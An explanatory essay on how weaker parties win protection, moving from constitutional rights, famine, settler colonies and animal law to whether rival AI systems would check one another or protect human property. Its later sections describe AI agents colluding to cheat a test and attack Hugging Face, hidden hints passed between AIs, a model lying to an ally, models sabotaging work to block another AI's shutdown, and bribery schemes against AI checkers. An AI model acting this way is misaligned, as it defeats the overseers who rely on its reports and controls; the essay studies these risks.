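A minority that can organize has more to bargain with. In *How constitutional rights matter* (2020), the legal scholars Chilton and Versteeg compared what constitutions promise with what governments do. They also ran survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and conducted case studies of five countries. Their summary, *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, reports that constitutional rights to form unions and political parties and to practise a religion were associated with better treatment in practice, while rights to free speech, education and freedom from torture were not. An earlier article, *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), tested six political rights in 186 countries and found the same division.

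Their explanation is that a written right rarely changes a government's behaviour unless somebody can punish the government for violating it. A union can do so because it has members, money and lawyers, and can call a strike, whereas people tortured in different police stations may not even know of one another. A standing organization helps with the coordination problem in Weingast's game because its members can expect one another to resist.

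The main doubt is about cause and effect, since a country with powerful unions is also more likely to write a right to unionize into its constitution. *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, a review of the book, acknowledges that violations are hard to count and causes hard to isolate, but still describes the findings as credible. Organized groups can also fail to protect themselves. Russia banned the Jehovah's Witnesses in 2017, and in 2021 Myanmar's army seized power from the National League for Democracy, which had won the election.

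An organization may protect only its own members. While the National League for Democracy was in government, the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, out of Myanmar. Most Rohingya had been unable to vote in the 2015 election that brought the party to power. The party's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, went to The Hague in 2019 to defend Myanmar against the charge of genocide.

### Famine and the press

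The economist Amartya Sen's *Development as Freedom* (1999) makes a much more hopeful claim, that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Rulers don't go hungry in a famine, but they face political consequences from elections, opposition parties and newspapers when others starve. Famines usually threaten only a small part of the population, so the victims' own votes can't explain the pressure on rulers. Sen argues that starvation is easy to photograph, and that rival politicians can win over sympathetic voters who aren't hungry by blaming the government for it.

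The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under a British government that answered to Parliament. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports, a cyclone had damaged the winter crop, and wartime spending had pushed up prices. Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply was only about 5% below its average for the previous five years, and blamed the deaths mainly on rural labourers' wages falling behind the price of rice. Some historians, including Cormac Ó Gráda, think the shortage was worse. On either account, government failure could have contributed to the deaths, because the War Cabinet refused or cut back requests for ships to bring grain.

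Bengalis had no vote for Parliament. Britain's main parties were governing together, and there was no general election between 1935 and 1945, so no large party stood to gain by attacking the government over the famine in Bengal. The province had elected ministers, but most adults could not vote and British officials kept the decisive powers. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of the dying. Sen credits its coverage, and above all its editorials that October, with forcing Parliament to take the famine seriously. Workers in Calcutta's war industries, whose labour the army needed, were safer throughout because their employers and the provincial government supplied them with cheap food. Most of the dead were rural people.

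India has had severe droughts since independence in 1947 but no famine on the scale of the one in wartime Bengal. During the drought of 1970–73, the state of Maharashtra employed up to about five million people on public works so that they could buy food. China had neither a free press nor an opposition when famine killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961. But independent India also had better transport than wartime Bengal and received a great deal of American wheat in the 1960s, so democracy alone doesn't explain why it avoided such a famine.

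Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess's *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002) tested the mechanism within India by comparing 16 states from 1958 to 1992. When food production fell by 10%, a state with median newspaper circulation increased public food distribution by about 1%, and one at the 75th percentile increased it by about 2.3%. Newspapers in local languages accounted for most of this. States where many people read newspapers may differ in other ways, but the study follows each state over time, so it is better evidence than a comparison between India and China.

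Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer found in 2009 that democracies had fewer famine deaths than autocracies, but not necessarily none. In their theory, even an elected government may do better politically by doing nothing when few people are hungry. Malawi's elected government sold most of its grain reserve before a food crisis in 2002, in which at least several hundred people died. In Sudan, about 250,000 southerners, mostly Dinka, died in a famine in 1988 under an elected government and a fairly free press. Government-armed militias were raiding them, and the civil war had prevented voting in much of the south. Defenders of Amartya Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies can say that Sudan was not one, but a stricter definition of democracy makes the claim apply to fewer countries.

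Sen did not think democracy ended ordinary hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen estimated that every eight years or so, more people died in India because of its higher normal death rate than had died in China's great famine. Slow malnutrition rarely makes the front page, so opposition politicians gain less by exposing it than by exposing a famine.

### Settler democracies

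In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), the sociologist Michael Mann argues that elections among colonists could make things worse for Indigenous people, because settlers tended to be more murderous the more they controlled colonial institutions. Imperial officials wanted trade, taxes and a cheap peace, and missionaries wanted converts, all of which required Indigenous people to stay alive. Settlers wanted the land, and local politicians needed settlers' votes. Georgia's pressure for Cherokee removal fits this pattern.

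California is one of Mann's strongest cases. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that its Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873, through disease, hunger and thousands of killings. The new state's elected government paid for militia campaigns against Native people, and Congress later repaid much of the cost. When the British government gave Western Australia self-government in 1890, it tried to keep some protection for Aboriginal people. The colony's constitution reserved about 1% of revenue for Aboriginal welfare, under a board that answered to the British-appointed governor. The settlers' parliament objected, and in 1897 the British government let it abolish the board.

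The number of settlers could explain much of this even if democracy had no effect. Britain gave self-government to colonies with many settlers, who also took a lot of land. Tasmania's settlers had no elected assembly during the worst of the killing there. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, Lothar von Trotha, a general sent from Berlin, ordered the destruction of the Herero in 1904, and at least half of them died. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had wanted to negotiate, partly because the colony needed Herero labour.

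Data on more recent killings also count against a general link between democracy and genocide. Barbara Harff (2003) examined 126 cases of civil war or regime collapse since 1955, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. Autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to commit such killings. But Harff classified national governments in the late twentieth century, when most of their subjects were legally citizens, whereas Mann's claim about settlers concerns places where the people being killed could not vote.

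## Animals under human law

Farm animals have less power than any of the people in the earlier cases. They can't vote, sign a treaty or go on strike, and no political party gains voters by freeing them. Countries with strong courts and rival parties still kill them in enormous numbers. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), shows that people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, most of them chickens. The total rose by about 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. It excludes fish, which the FAO measures by weight. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* adds that such totals also exclude the male chicks killed by the egg industry.

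### Property that cannot sue

American law treats an animal as property, so its owner may sell, confine or kill it unless a statute forbids this. If a neighbour's dog kills a hen, the neighbour owes the farmer money. Ownership gives the hen a little protection, because the farmer loses money if it starves. But he has no financial reason to give it room to spread its wings if eggs are cheaper to produce in small cages. Hens are very useful to people but have almost no leverage, because they can't choose to withhold their eggs.

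Few federal laws limit how owners treat animals on farms. A 1958 law requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them, but the Department of Agriculture doesn't apply it to poultry, which make up the great majority of the land animals Americans eat. The Animal Welfare Act of 1966 leaves out animals raised for food. Many state cruelty laws exempt customary farming practices, so a practice can become legal because most farmers have adopted it.

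Animals also cannot bring cases on their own behalf. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, could not use habeas corpus, the procedure by which prisoners challenge their detention. A person who sues over an animal's treatment usually has to show an injury of his own. In 1998 a federal appeals court let Marc Jurnove sue over the conditions of primates at a Long Island zoo because seeing them had distressed him, but he later lost the case. Reclassifying animals doesn't necessarily help them either. Germany's civil code has stated since 1990 that animals are not things, but it still applies the rules for things to them unless another law provides otherwise.

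The limited legal protection animals have comes from people who sympathize with them, and it favors the species those people like most. In 2018 Congress banned the slaughter of dogs and cats for food. It did nothing similar for pigs, which many researchers consider at least as intelligent as dogs.

### California's Proposition 12

Americans who sympathize with animals have made some of their largest gains by bypassing legislatures. In about half of the states, citizens can put a proposed law to a popular vote. Massachusetts voters approved minimum space requirements for pigs, calves and hens in 2016. California voters approved a similar law, Proposition 12, in 2018, with more than 7.5 million votes, or 63%, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*.

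Proposition 12 bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs whose housing kept them from lying down, standing up, stretching their limbs or turning around freely, and of pork from those pigs' immediate offspring. Courthouse News reported that a sow must have 24 square feet (about 2.2 square metres). California imports almost all of its pork, so the law mainly affects farms in other states. These include Iowa, the largest pork producer, where citizens can't propose laws by petition.

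The pork industry sued, arguing that California was interfering with trade between the states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the industry by five to four. The producers had conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, and the Court refused to create a rule striking down state laws merely because they have large effects in other states.

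The result was even closer than the vote count. The producers also asked the courts to weigh the law's burden on trade against its benefits. To succeed, they needed a majority to agree both that the burden might be substantial and that judges could do this weighing. Five justices agreed on the burden and six on the weighing, but only the four dissenters, who would have let the lawsuit continue, agreed on both.

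None of the justices treated the pigs as having rights. In a part of his opinion that two others joined, Justice Neil Gorsuch described the law as serving the "moral and health interests" of California's residents. The Supreme Court's official report lists 26 states and the federal government on the producers' side, and 14 other states and the District of Columbia on California's. The states that supported California may have cared about pigs, but they also had an interest in keeping their power to decide what their shops sell. The pigs probably benefited from that interest, which checks and balances normally produce.

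People also disagree about whether the law is good for pigs. Its opponents argued that existing farming practices protect sows better, for example by preventing them from attacking one another. The American Veterinary Medical Association calls the law's requirements "not scientifically based", according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026), while the Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, wants the association to withdraw its support for overriding the law. Researchers can test which housing sows prefer, but sows have no way to object if people ignore the results.

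### Attempts to override it

The ruling left Congress free to override Proposition 12. Straight Arrow's *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* describes the main attempts. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas and Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa introduced a bill in 2023, but it stalled. Hinson tried again in July 2025 with the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from applying their housing standards to animals raised elsewhere. The House added this to its farm bill, a large package of farm and food policy, and passed the bill by 224 to 200 on 30 April 2026. Common Dreams' *The Farm Bill’s 'Save Our Bacon' Provision Attacks State's Rights and Voters*, an opinion piece by opponents, claims that an amendment to remove the provision had enough votes to pass but that a House committee blocked it.

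Passing the override was harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. John Boozman, the Republican who chairs the Senate's agriculture committee, wanted to do something about Proposition 12. But The New Lede's *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown* reports that he doubted "there's a single Democrat that would vote for it". Marshall withdrew his sponsorship in June, and in September the committee approved a farm bill without the override. *Daybreak Friday, June 26* (Miller, 2026) had described Boozman as highly optimistic that the override would get through Congress by another path that year.

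The override was still not law in early December 2026. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and would take control in January, so its supporters had only a few weeks left. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggested that the farm bill could join a year-end package, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). A day later, *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0* (Wyant, 2026) reported that disagreements over livestock rules and food aid still threatened the bill.

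The filibuster, which southern senators once used against civil rights bills, has helped to keep California's Proposition 12, a law that protects pigs. It can do this only because the law already exists. The same 60-vote requirement would make a national version very hard to pass, and most states have no similar law.

Some farmers now defend the law out of self-interest. Moynihan (2026) reports in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’* that Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer, gets about 5% more for the hogs he sells in California. Russ Kremer, another Missouri farmer, claims in Missouri News Service's *MO Farmer Says 'Save Our Bacon Act' Threatens Emerging Pork Markets* (2026) that the share of farms meeting the standard has risen from 8% or 9% to 40%, but Straight Arrow cites government data that put the share at about 27%. Dozens of Democratic senators mentioned farmers' investments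 when they promised to oppose an override.

Sympathizers thus created a group of insiders, farmers who lose money if the protection ends. That makes the law more durable than moral concern alone would. But those farmers have no reason to want even larger pens, which would make their investments out of date. Consumers also pay for the law. The pork producers' association cites a study that found price rises of nearly 20% in California for the products the law covers, but critics consider that figure overstated.

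### Cages and tails in the European Union

The European Union has stricter animal welfare laws than the United States, and its treaties have recognised animals as sentient beings since 2009. Enforcement has been uneven. A 1999 law banned bare "battery" cages for hens from January 2012, but 13 of the 27 member states had not fully complied by then. The European Commission took action against all 13. Most complied within about two years, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Italy and Greece. The law still allows larger cages with a perch and a nest that give each hen 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper.

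The EU's rule on pigs' tails has worked much less well. Farmers dock piglets' tails because bored or crowded pigs bite them. EU law has banned routine docking since the 1990s, and farmers are supposed to improve the pigs' conditions first. But the Commission's inspectors have found routine docking in most member states, with Sweden and Finland the main exceptions.

Part of the difference is probably that an inspector can easily see an illegal cage, but a docked tail may be legal if the farmer tried other measures first. Egg producers who had paid for new housing also wanted the Commission to stop competitors from undercutting them. Few pig farmers had paid to keep tails intact, so few had the same reason to demand enforcement.

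### Hens, ants and advanced AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI much more capable than people would probably destroy humanity, see a warning in how people treat animals. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine AIs that respect one another's property. As part of a broader case against relying on law to protect people from AI, they argue that an AI that took things from humans need not alarm the others, just as nobody thinks a man is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. They add that animals have no legal protection beyond what suits human "values and taste", a claim that fits the American and European evidence well.

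The example holds for eggs, but people judge one another by how they treat animals. A man who tortured the hen would lose the trust of many of his neighbours, even if he owned it, because they already think torture is wrong. Most of them see nothing wrong with taking eggs. An AI that robbed humans could therefore damage its reputation among other AIs, but only if they already disapproved of robbing humans or feared being robbed next.

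Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate well enough to agree on anything. Ants could do plenty of useful work, she says, such as cleaning narrow spaces or driving off other insects, and we can't get this work by force. She guesses that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food. Her argument challenges the claim, sometimes made, that advanced AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants, since humans and AI systems can already talk to each other.

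The greater honeyguide, a wild African bird, gives her some support. It leads people to bees' nests, they take the honey, and it eats the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that when honey hunters in Mozambique made a traditional call, the chance that a bird would guide them rose from about a third to two-thirds. So people do cooperate with an animal when they can signal to it and it offers something they can't easily get by themselves. But Brian Wood and colleagues reported in 2014 that Hadza hunters in Tanzania often burn or bury the leftover wax instead of leaving it for the birds, apparently to keep them hungry and willing to guide.

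Horses are a worse precedent. They understand many commands, and people depended on them for thousands of years. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 but only about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and trucks did their work more cheaply. Economists are right that a party that is better at everything can still gain from trade, but this doesn't guarantee the weaker party enough income to live on, especially if the stronger party has another use for the weaker one's land.

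### Which differences bear on protection

Pigs are cleverer than hens, but people farm and kill them too, so humans' intelligence may protect them from AI less than people suppose. The ability to communicate wouldn't give an AI a reason to care what humans want, but it is more useful than intelligence because it lets humans trade and say what they want. A sympathetic AI wouldn't have to guess, as veterinarians and campaigners do when they argue about what sows want.

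Unlike other animals, humans can also make contracts. A contract protects the weaker party if the stronger one expects to lose something by breaking it. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States, which expelled them anyway once it had little to fear from doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds before making a deal, which humans could not do. If so, humans might be left out of the most important agreements even if they can talk to AIs.

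Unlike hens, which have never owned anything, humans now own almost everything. They can use that property to bargain before AI systems hold most of the power, as white South Africans could in 1994. Once AIs have that power, ownership protects humans only if the AIs have their own reasons to respect it.

Humans build and train the AI systems that might later rule them, while hens had no influence on what people came to care about. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases. Nearly all of animals' legal protection depends on sympathizers, so a weaker party has a large advantage if it can help decide whether the stronger one is sympathetic. Humans may still fail to make AI systems sympathetic, because training doesn't always produce the motives that developers intend.

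The sympathy would also have to be stronger than what most people feel for farm animals. Most Californians who voted to give sows room to turn around presumably kept eating pork.

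## The proposal that AI systems check one another

Some people who worry about advanced AI would rather not depend on any one system being sympathetic to humans. They want many systems with different makers and aims, so that if one tries to seize power, the others have the means and motive to stop it, much as Madison hoped ambitious politicians would check one another.

### Three versions of the proposal

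The most detailed version of the proposal comes from the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes new technologies. *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of its book *Gaming the Future*, describes civilization as already a kind of superintelligence, in which markets and institutions combine the knowledge of millions of specialists who can cooperate without agreeing on a common goal. The institute would add AI systems to this arrangement as new participants instead of building one system to run everything.

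Each AI would be a small player among many and could gain more by trading with the others than by fighting them, so it would support the rules that make trade possible. Where AI systems control machinery that could hurt people, the institute wants them to check one another. Its model is the U.S. Constitution, whose checks it considers worth the delays they cause. The institute also argues that trying to build a single dominant AI could start a war. If one country seemed close to having one, its nuclear-armed rivals would have a reason to attack first, even if the AI would never have worked.

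David Brin, a science-fiction writer, calls his version reciprocal accountability. He points out that people already face clever, hostile opponents, such as the other side's lawyer, and cope by hiring their own. He wants each AI to have a registered identity, so that others can tell which system did what, and wants to reward AIs that report one another's misconduct. The registered identity fills a gap in the Foresight plan, because a program that can copy itself and change its name is hard to hold to its promises.

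Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, is more afraid of concentrated power than of AI itself. *Two AI futures to choose from* contrasts a world run by one all-powerful AI with a "plural" world where almost everyone has access to powerful models. Naam thinks history favours plural societies, and that anyone who prefers a single AI has to prove that AI is an exception. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) adds that customers can easily switch between language models, so he doesn't expect any developer to gain a lasting monopoly. He would like developers to have their AIs checked by other developers' AIs. He says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction.

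All of these versions need AI systems to be roughly equal in strength, to want different things, and to have some reason to take people's side. They meet these needs in different ways:

| Version | Comparable strength | Differing interests | Reason to side with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foresight Institute | No AI comes close to matching all the others together | Many specialised AIs pursue many goals | People have something useful to trade |
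| Brin | An AI's rivals are able enough to catch it | AIs want rewards more than they want to protect one another | People pay for reports of misconduct |
| Naam | Defenders' models keep up with attackers' models | Developers compete for customers | People own the AIs and direct them |

In Naam's version, people are still insiders, because the AIs are tools and the balance is mostly among the people who use them. The Foresight Institute expects AIs to become participants with their own goals. Naam's version has more historical support, since people have often checked other people, but that support would disappear if the AIs stopped doing what their owners wanted.

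### How many separate AIs there would be

A thousand copies of one model might all make the same decision, so counting AIs doesn't tell us how many checks there are. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who tried to predict AI's progress year by year in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), told Rodriguez in a podcast interview that one to five companies might each run a million copies of their best one to three AIs. He thought about ten minds would then decide almost everything.

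Craig Kaplan, who builds AI systems, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. In Shapira's *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, a debate from November 2026, he claims that networks of AIs checking one another's work could cut that risk a thousandfold. Suppose ten AIs each have an even chance of exposing a dangerous plan, and that their chances are independent. All ten would miss it once in 2¹⁰ cases, or 1 in 1,024, which is just enough for the reduction Kaplan claims. But they would miss it half the time if all ten always reached the same verdict.

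Models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Similar mistakes don't imply similar goals, but a checker is not much use if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

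Developers may also build systems out of many agents to save money. Jang, in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, describes a paper in which researchers at Google DeepMind expect general intelligence to come from groups of cheap, specialised agents, because the best models are too expensive for most jobs. That would increase the number of agents, but not necessarily the number of developers whose models they run on.

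### Why the AIs might side with one another

Even AIs with different goals might do better by making a deal than by policing one another. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes a scenario with humanity and 20 superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky argues that the 20 would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humans, because humans couldn't reason about the AIs' code reliably enough to join their agreements.

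Yudkowsky then describes how a checker could go wrong. One AI designs microscopic machines for people but secretly wants to make as many staples as possible. A second AI, which secretly wants paper clips, checks the designs. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. The designer needn't know what the checker wants, since half the universe would be useful for almost any purpose. But the checker must be able to verify the commitment, which is why Yudkowsky says the scheme works only for AIs beyond the human level.

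Suppose, for illustration, that the designer offers the checker half of everything to join the plot. The checker cares only about its expected share, and sees a 10% chance that the plot would succeed and the designer would keep its word. The bribe is then worth 5% of everything, so people would have to offer the checker more than that to stay honest. The offer would work only if they owned that much and the checker trusted them to hand it over. The reward needed depends heavily on how ambitious the checker is. An AI with modest wants would need much less, because it might prefer a small but certain reward to a one-in-ten chance of half of everything.

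The investor Peter McCluskey has compared *Gaming the Future* with Yudkowsky's list and expects something between the two. He worries that AIs could keep one another in check and deal with one another voluntarily, yet treat humans as an unchecked government would treat people it has little need for. He compares this to the position of cats, which have been remarkably good at getting people to feed them, pet them and pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to neuter cats, and cats have no way to influence that.

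McCluskey also doubts that the institute's rule of voluntary dealing would settle enough disputes. Computers give off heat, and a very large population of AIs could warm the Earth enough to make it hard for people to live on. It is unclear whether this warming counts as an involuntary interaction, or why AIs that were comfortable in the heat would agree that it does.

The Foresight Institute's own model, the U.S. Constitution, has the same problem. The institute credits the Constitution with giving most citizens better lives, but its checks did not protect people who had no part in them, as the history of slavery shows.

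Kokotajlo made a historical version of the argument in a comment on an internet forum. He imagines a prophet in a Native American tribe who notices that Europeans have laws to keep the peace among themselves. The prophet advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power. "He would have been disastrously wrong," Kokotajlo writes. European states fought each other constantly and still divided up other continents, as they did in Africa. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* tells a similar story about a tribal leader who tries to play two industrial nations against each other. The nations communicate better with each other than with him, see through his plan, and exploit his people together.

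The prophet would not have been wrong at first, however. Rivalry between empires gave Native peoples around the Great Lakes some protection, but that protection had gone by the time the Cherokees relied on treaties and courts. Kokotajlo's example is therefore better evidence that such protection does not last than that it never works.

### Why the division might not be AIs against humans

AIs may find it hard to make the deals Yudkowsky describes. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Today's systems are huge neural networks, and nobody has found a place in them where their goals are written down. The AIs would also have to agree on how to split the gains. And breaking a promise might be safer for an AI than for a person, because an AI can hide copies of itself from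 anyone trying to punish it.

These obstacles could shrink. Tools that let people read an AI's intentions would probably also help AIs verify one another's promises. The Foresight Institute cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that programs able to inspect each other's code might cooperate where we would normally expect betrayal. The institute also warns that AIs might use this ability to "out-cooperate" humans. If the ability grows gradually, though, people may see small cases of collusion before large ones and have time to respond.

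Even if AIs get good at making deals, they might make some of them with people. An AI that wants staples has no natural loyalty to one that wants paper clips, and both might find people easier to satisfy than each other. A conflict could then have AIs and people on both sides. European governments shared trade, religion and intermarried royal families when they divided Africa, while AIs with very different goals might have little in common except that they are AIs.

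AIs might also share a fear of being switched off. This seems the best reason to expect them to unite against people, who could shut down or retrain any of them. As long as people can switch AIs off, each AI has a reason to want their help against its rivals, but all the AIs have a reason to take that power away. Once people have lost it, the AIs no longer need to unite against them or seek their help.

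Sceptics of an AI coalition add that AIs start out working for particular people and companies, unlike European colonists, who arrived as foreigners with their own governments. Kokotajlo replies with an imaginary island, Atlantis, which can't be invaded from the sea. From 1500 its people hire Europeans as craftsmen and servants, but their religion forbids them to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders by 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge just because the Europeans had begun as their employees. The comparison is fair only if the Europeans keep their own loyalties, whereas developers try to choose the loyalties of their AIs.

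One contributor to *Plurality and 6pack care* guesses that even groups of moderately capable agents would almost inevitably lead to more powerful systems, which would either take power directly or steer the people supposed to be in charge. An AI that steers its owner would undermine Naam's version in particular, because the owner would still appear to be an insider.

### What people could offer a rival AI

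The coalition models imply that a rival AI would want people's help if it could win with them and not without them. Suppose the stronger of two rival AIs holds 40 units of power, the weaker one holds 36 and people hold 24. Neither AI has more than half, so people are pivotal. Now suppose that both AIs double in power every year and people do not grow at all:

| Year | Stronger AI | Weaker AI | People | Weaker AI and people together | Are people pivotal? |
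| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 24 | 60 | Yes |
| 1 | 80 | 72 | 24 | 96 | Yes |
| 2 | 160 | 144 | 24 | 168 | Yes |
| 3 | 320 | 288 | 24 | 312 | No |

The two AIs stay equally well matched, with the stronger always a ninth more powerful than the weaker. But people have to fill the gap between them, and it doubles each year, from 4 units to 32. By the third year the stronger AI can beat the weaker one and people combined. A balance among AIs could therefore last indefinitely yet stop protecting people after three years. People would stay pivotal for longer if their own power grew with the AIs', for instance because they owned a share of what the AIs produced.

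Adding more AIs doesn't reliably help. If Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences were equally strong, a small human contribution would matter only when they split ten against ten. If each chose its side by tossing a coin, this would happen about 18% of the time. With 21, an even split would be impossible, so people could change the outcome only if they were stronger than one of the AIs.

People may still have things to offer that a single measure of power leaves out. At present they run the power stations, chip factories and armies, so an AI that wanted to weaken a rival could ask them to cut off the rival's electricity. People might also ask for less in return for their help. Another AI might demand half of everything, while people might settle for keeping the Earth. In a close contest, an AI that needed one more ally could choose people for that reason.

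How long this lasts depends on how soon AIs can run the power stations themselves. The Foresight Institute thinks people should strengthen their own position with help from AI, perhaps by merging with it, rather than rely on keeping AIs weak. That might keep some people in the balance of power, but those who could not afford the improvements, or did not want them, could become outsiders to the people who had them.

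Kokotajlo sees two further problems. He expects that AIs will soon find it easier to win people's support with persuasive lies than with promises they intend to keep. He also thinks that in a war between AIs, the side that didn't have to worry about harming people would have an advantage, so people might be more of a burden than a help.

People could partly protect themselves against false promises by asking for what they are promised before they help, and by choosing something they could keep using without the AI's goodwill, as women in Colorado could with the vote. It is harder to think of an equivalent that people could use against much more capable AIs. Control over the AIs' electricity supply might be one, if people could keep it.

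### How AI agents have cooperated so far

Probably the largest known case of AI agents cooperating without permission happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined it for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had put each one in a separate computing environment. But according to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it.

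Wijk and colleagues found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the scoring system worked. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last.

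*Brief independent investigation* describes one agent that judged another agent's actions malicious and decided not to join the attack. The other 500 or so agents that stayed out may also have disapproved, or they may have been doing something else. Refusing to join helps the victim only if it slows the attack or someone finds out in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

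These agents all came from OpenAI and were all trying to pass the same test, so they had little reason to oppose one another. Their behaviour is little evidence of whether an AI from Google or Anthropic would have joined them, ignored them or reported them. It does show that putting agents in separate environments may not stop them from cooperating. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises, though they stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

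People who supervise AIs may also miss what the AIs tell each other. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in which an AI adviser had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When asked about the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hint and gave investment advice based on it. Brin's rewards for reporting misconduct would be more useful in such cases, because another AI might notice what a human supervisor had missed.

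In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran models from different developers through tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished those who betrayed them. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. These differences are mildly encouraging for people who hope that rival AIs won't act as one. But each game had only two players, so the tournaments couldn't test whether models would join together to exploit a weaker third party.

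In the same year Alex Duffy, writing for the publication *Every*, had models from several developers play *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances among the European powers before the First World War. In one game OpenAI's o3 recruited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. It then eliminated Claude and won. So AIs from different developers can betray each other, but o3 also recruited its ally with a lie, which is how Kokotajlo expects AIs to recruit people.

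The least encouraging result for mutual checks comes from Yujin Potter and colleagues, who tested seven American and Chinese models in 2026. In simulated workplace tasks, models sometimes tried, without being asked, to stop people from shutting down another AI. Some deliberately put errors in their work to protect it. They did this more often for an AI that had cooperated with them before, but sometimes for one that had not. The models may have been imitating the loyalty they had read about in human stories, or may have guessed that the situation was not real, but a checker that covers for the AI it is checking is a problem whatever its reason. But the researchers didn't offer the models anything for reporting on the other AI, so we can't tell whether Brin's rewards would have changed their behaviour.

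## The argument that AI systems would respect human property

A balance of power among AI systems would do little to protect people if none of the systems needed their help. Some writers think people could still be safe. AIs that traded and invested would need property law among themselves, and under the present law people own almost everything. If the AIs kept the present law, people could live on rents and dividends after machines took over all the work.

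The argument has three versions, each giving AIs a different reason to leave human property alone. The economist Robin Hanson imagines AIs using the same law for themselves and for humans. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think AIs would gain more by trading with people than by fighting them. Guive Assadi thinks AIs that robbed people would have to fear for their own property.

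The versions also differ in how much people would keep. People could survive but own nothing. They could have a secure share, meaning property that nobody will take from them, even if it is a tiny part of all wealth. Or they could control the future, meaning they own or govern enough to decide what happens, including what the law will be. A pensioner with a paid-off house has a secure share of her country's wealth but almost no control over the country.

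### Humans as retirees

Hanson's short blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) argues against the view that what matters most about future robots is whether they share human values. Hanson asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want to know whether they could earn a living there, what things cost and whether anyone would rob them, and would care much less about how the inhabitants answer surveys on values. Someone choosing a country to retire to wouldn't even need the inhabitants to want her skills.

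Hanson argues that once robots are far more capable than people, people will be in the position of retirees. They will have little to sell, so they will mainly need the robots to respect their property. In his view, if robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people's savings should secure them a comfortable place in a very rich world, though not a central or controlling one.

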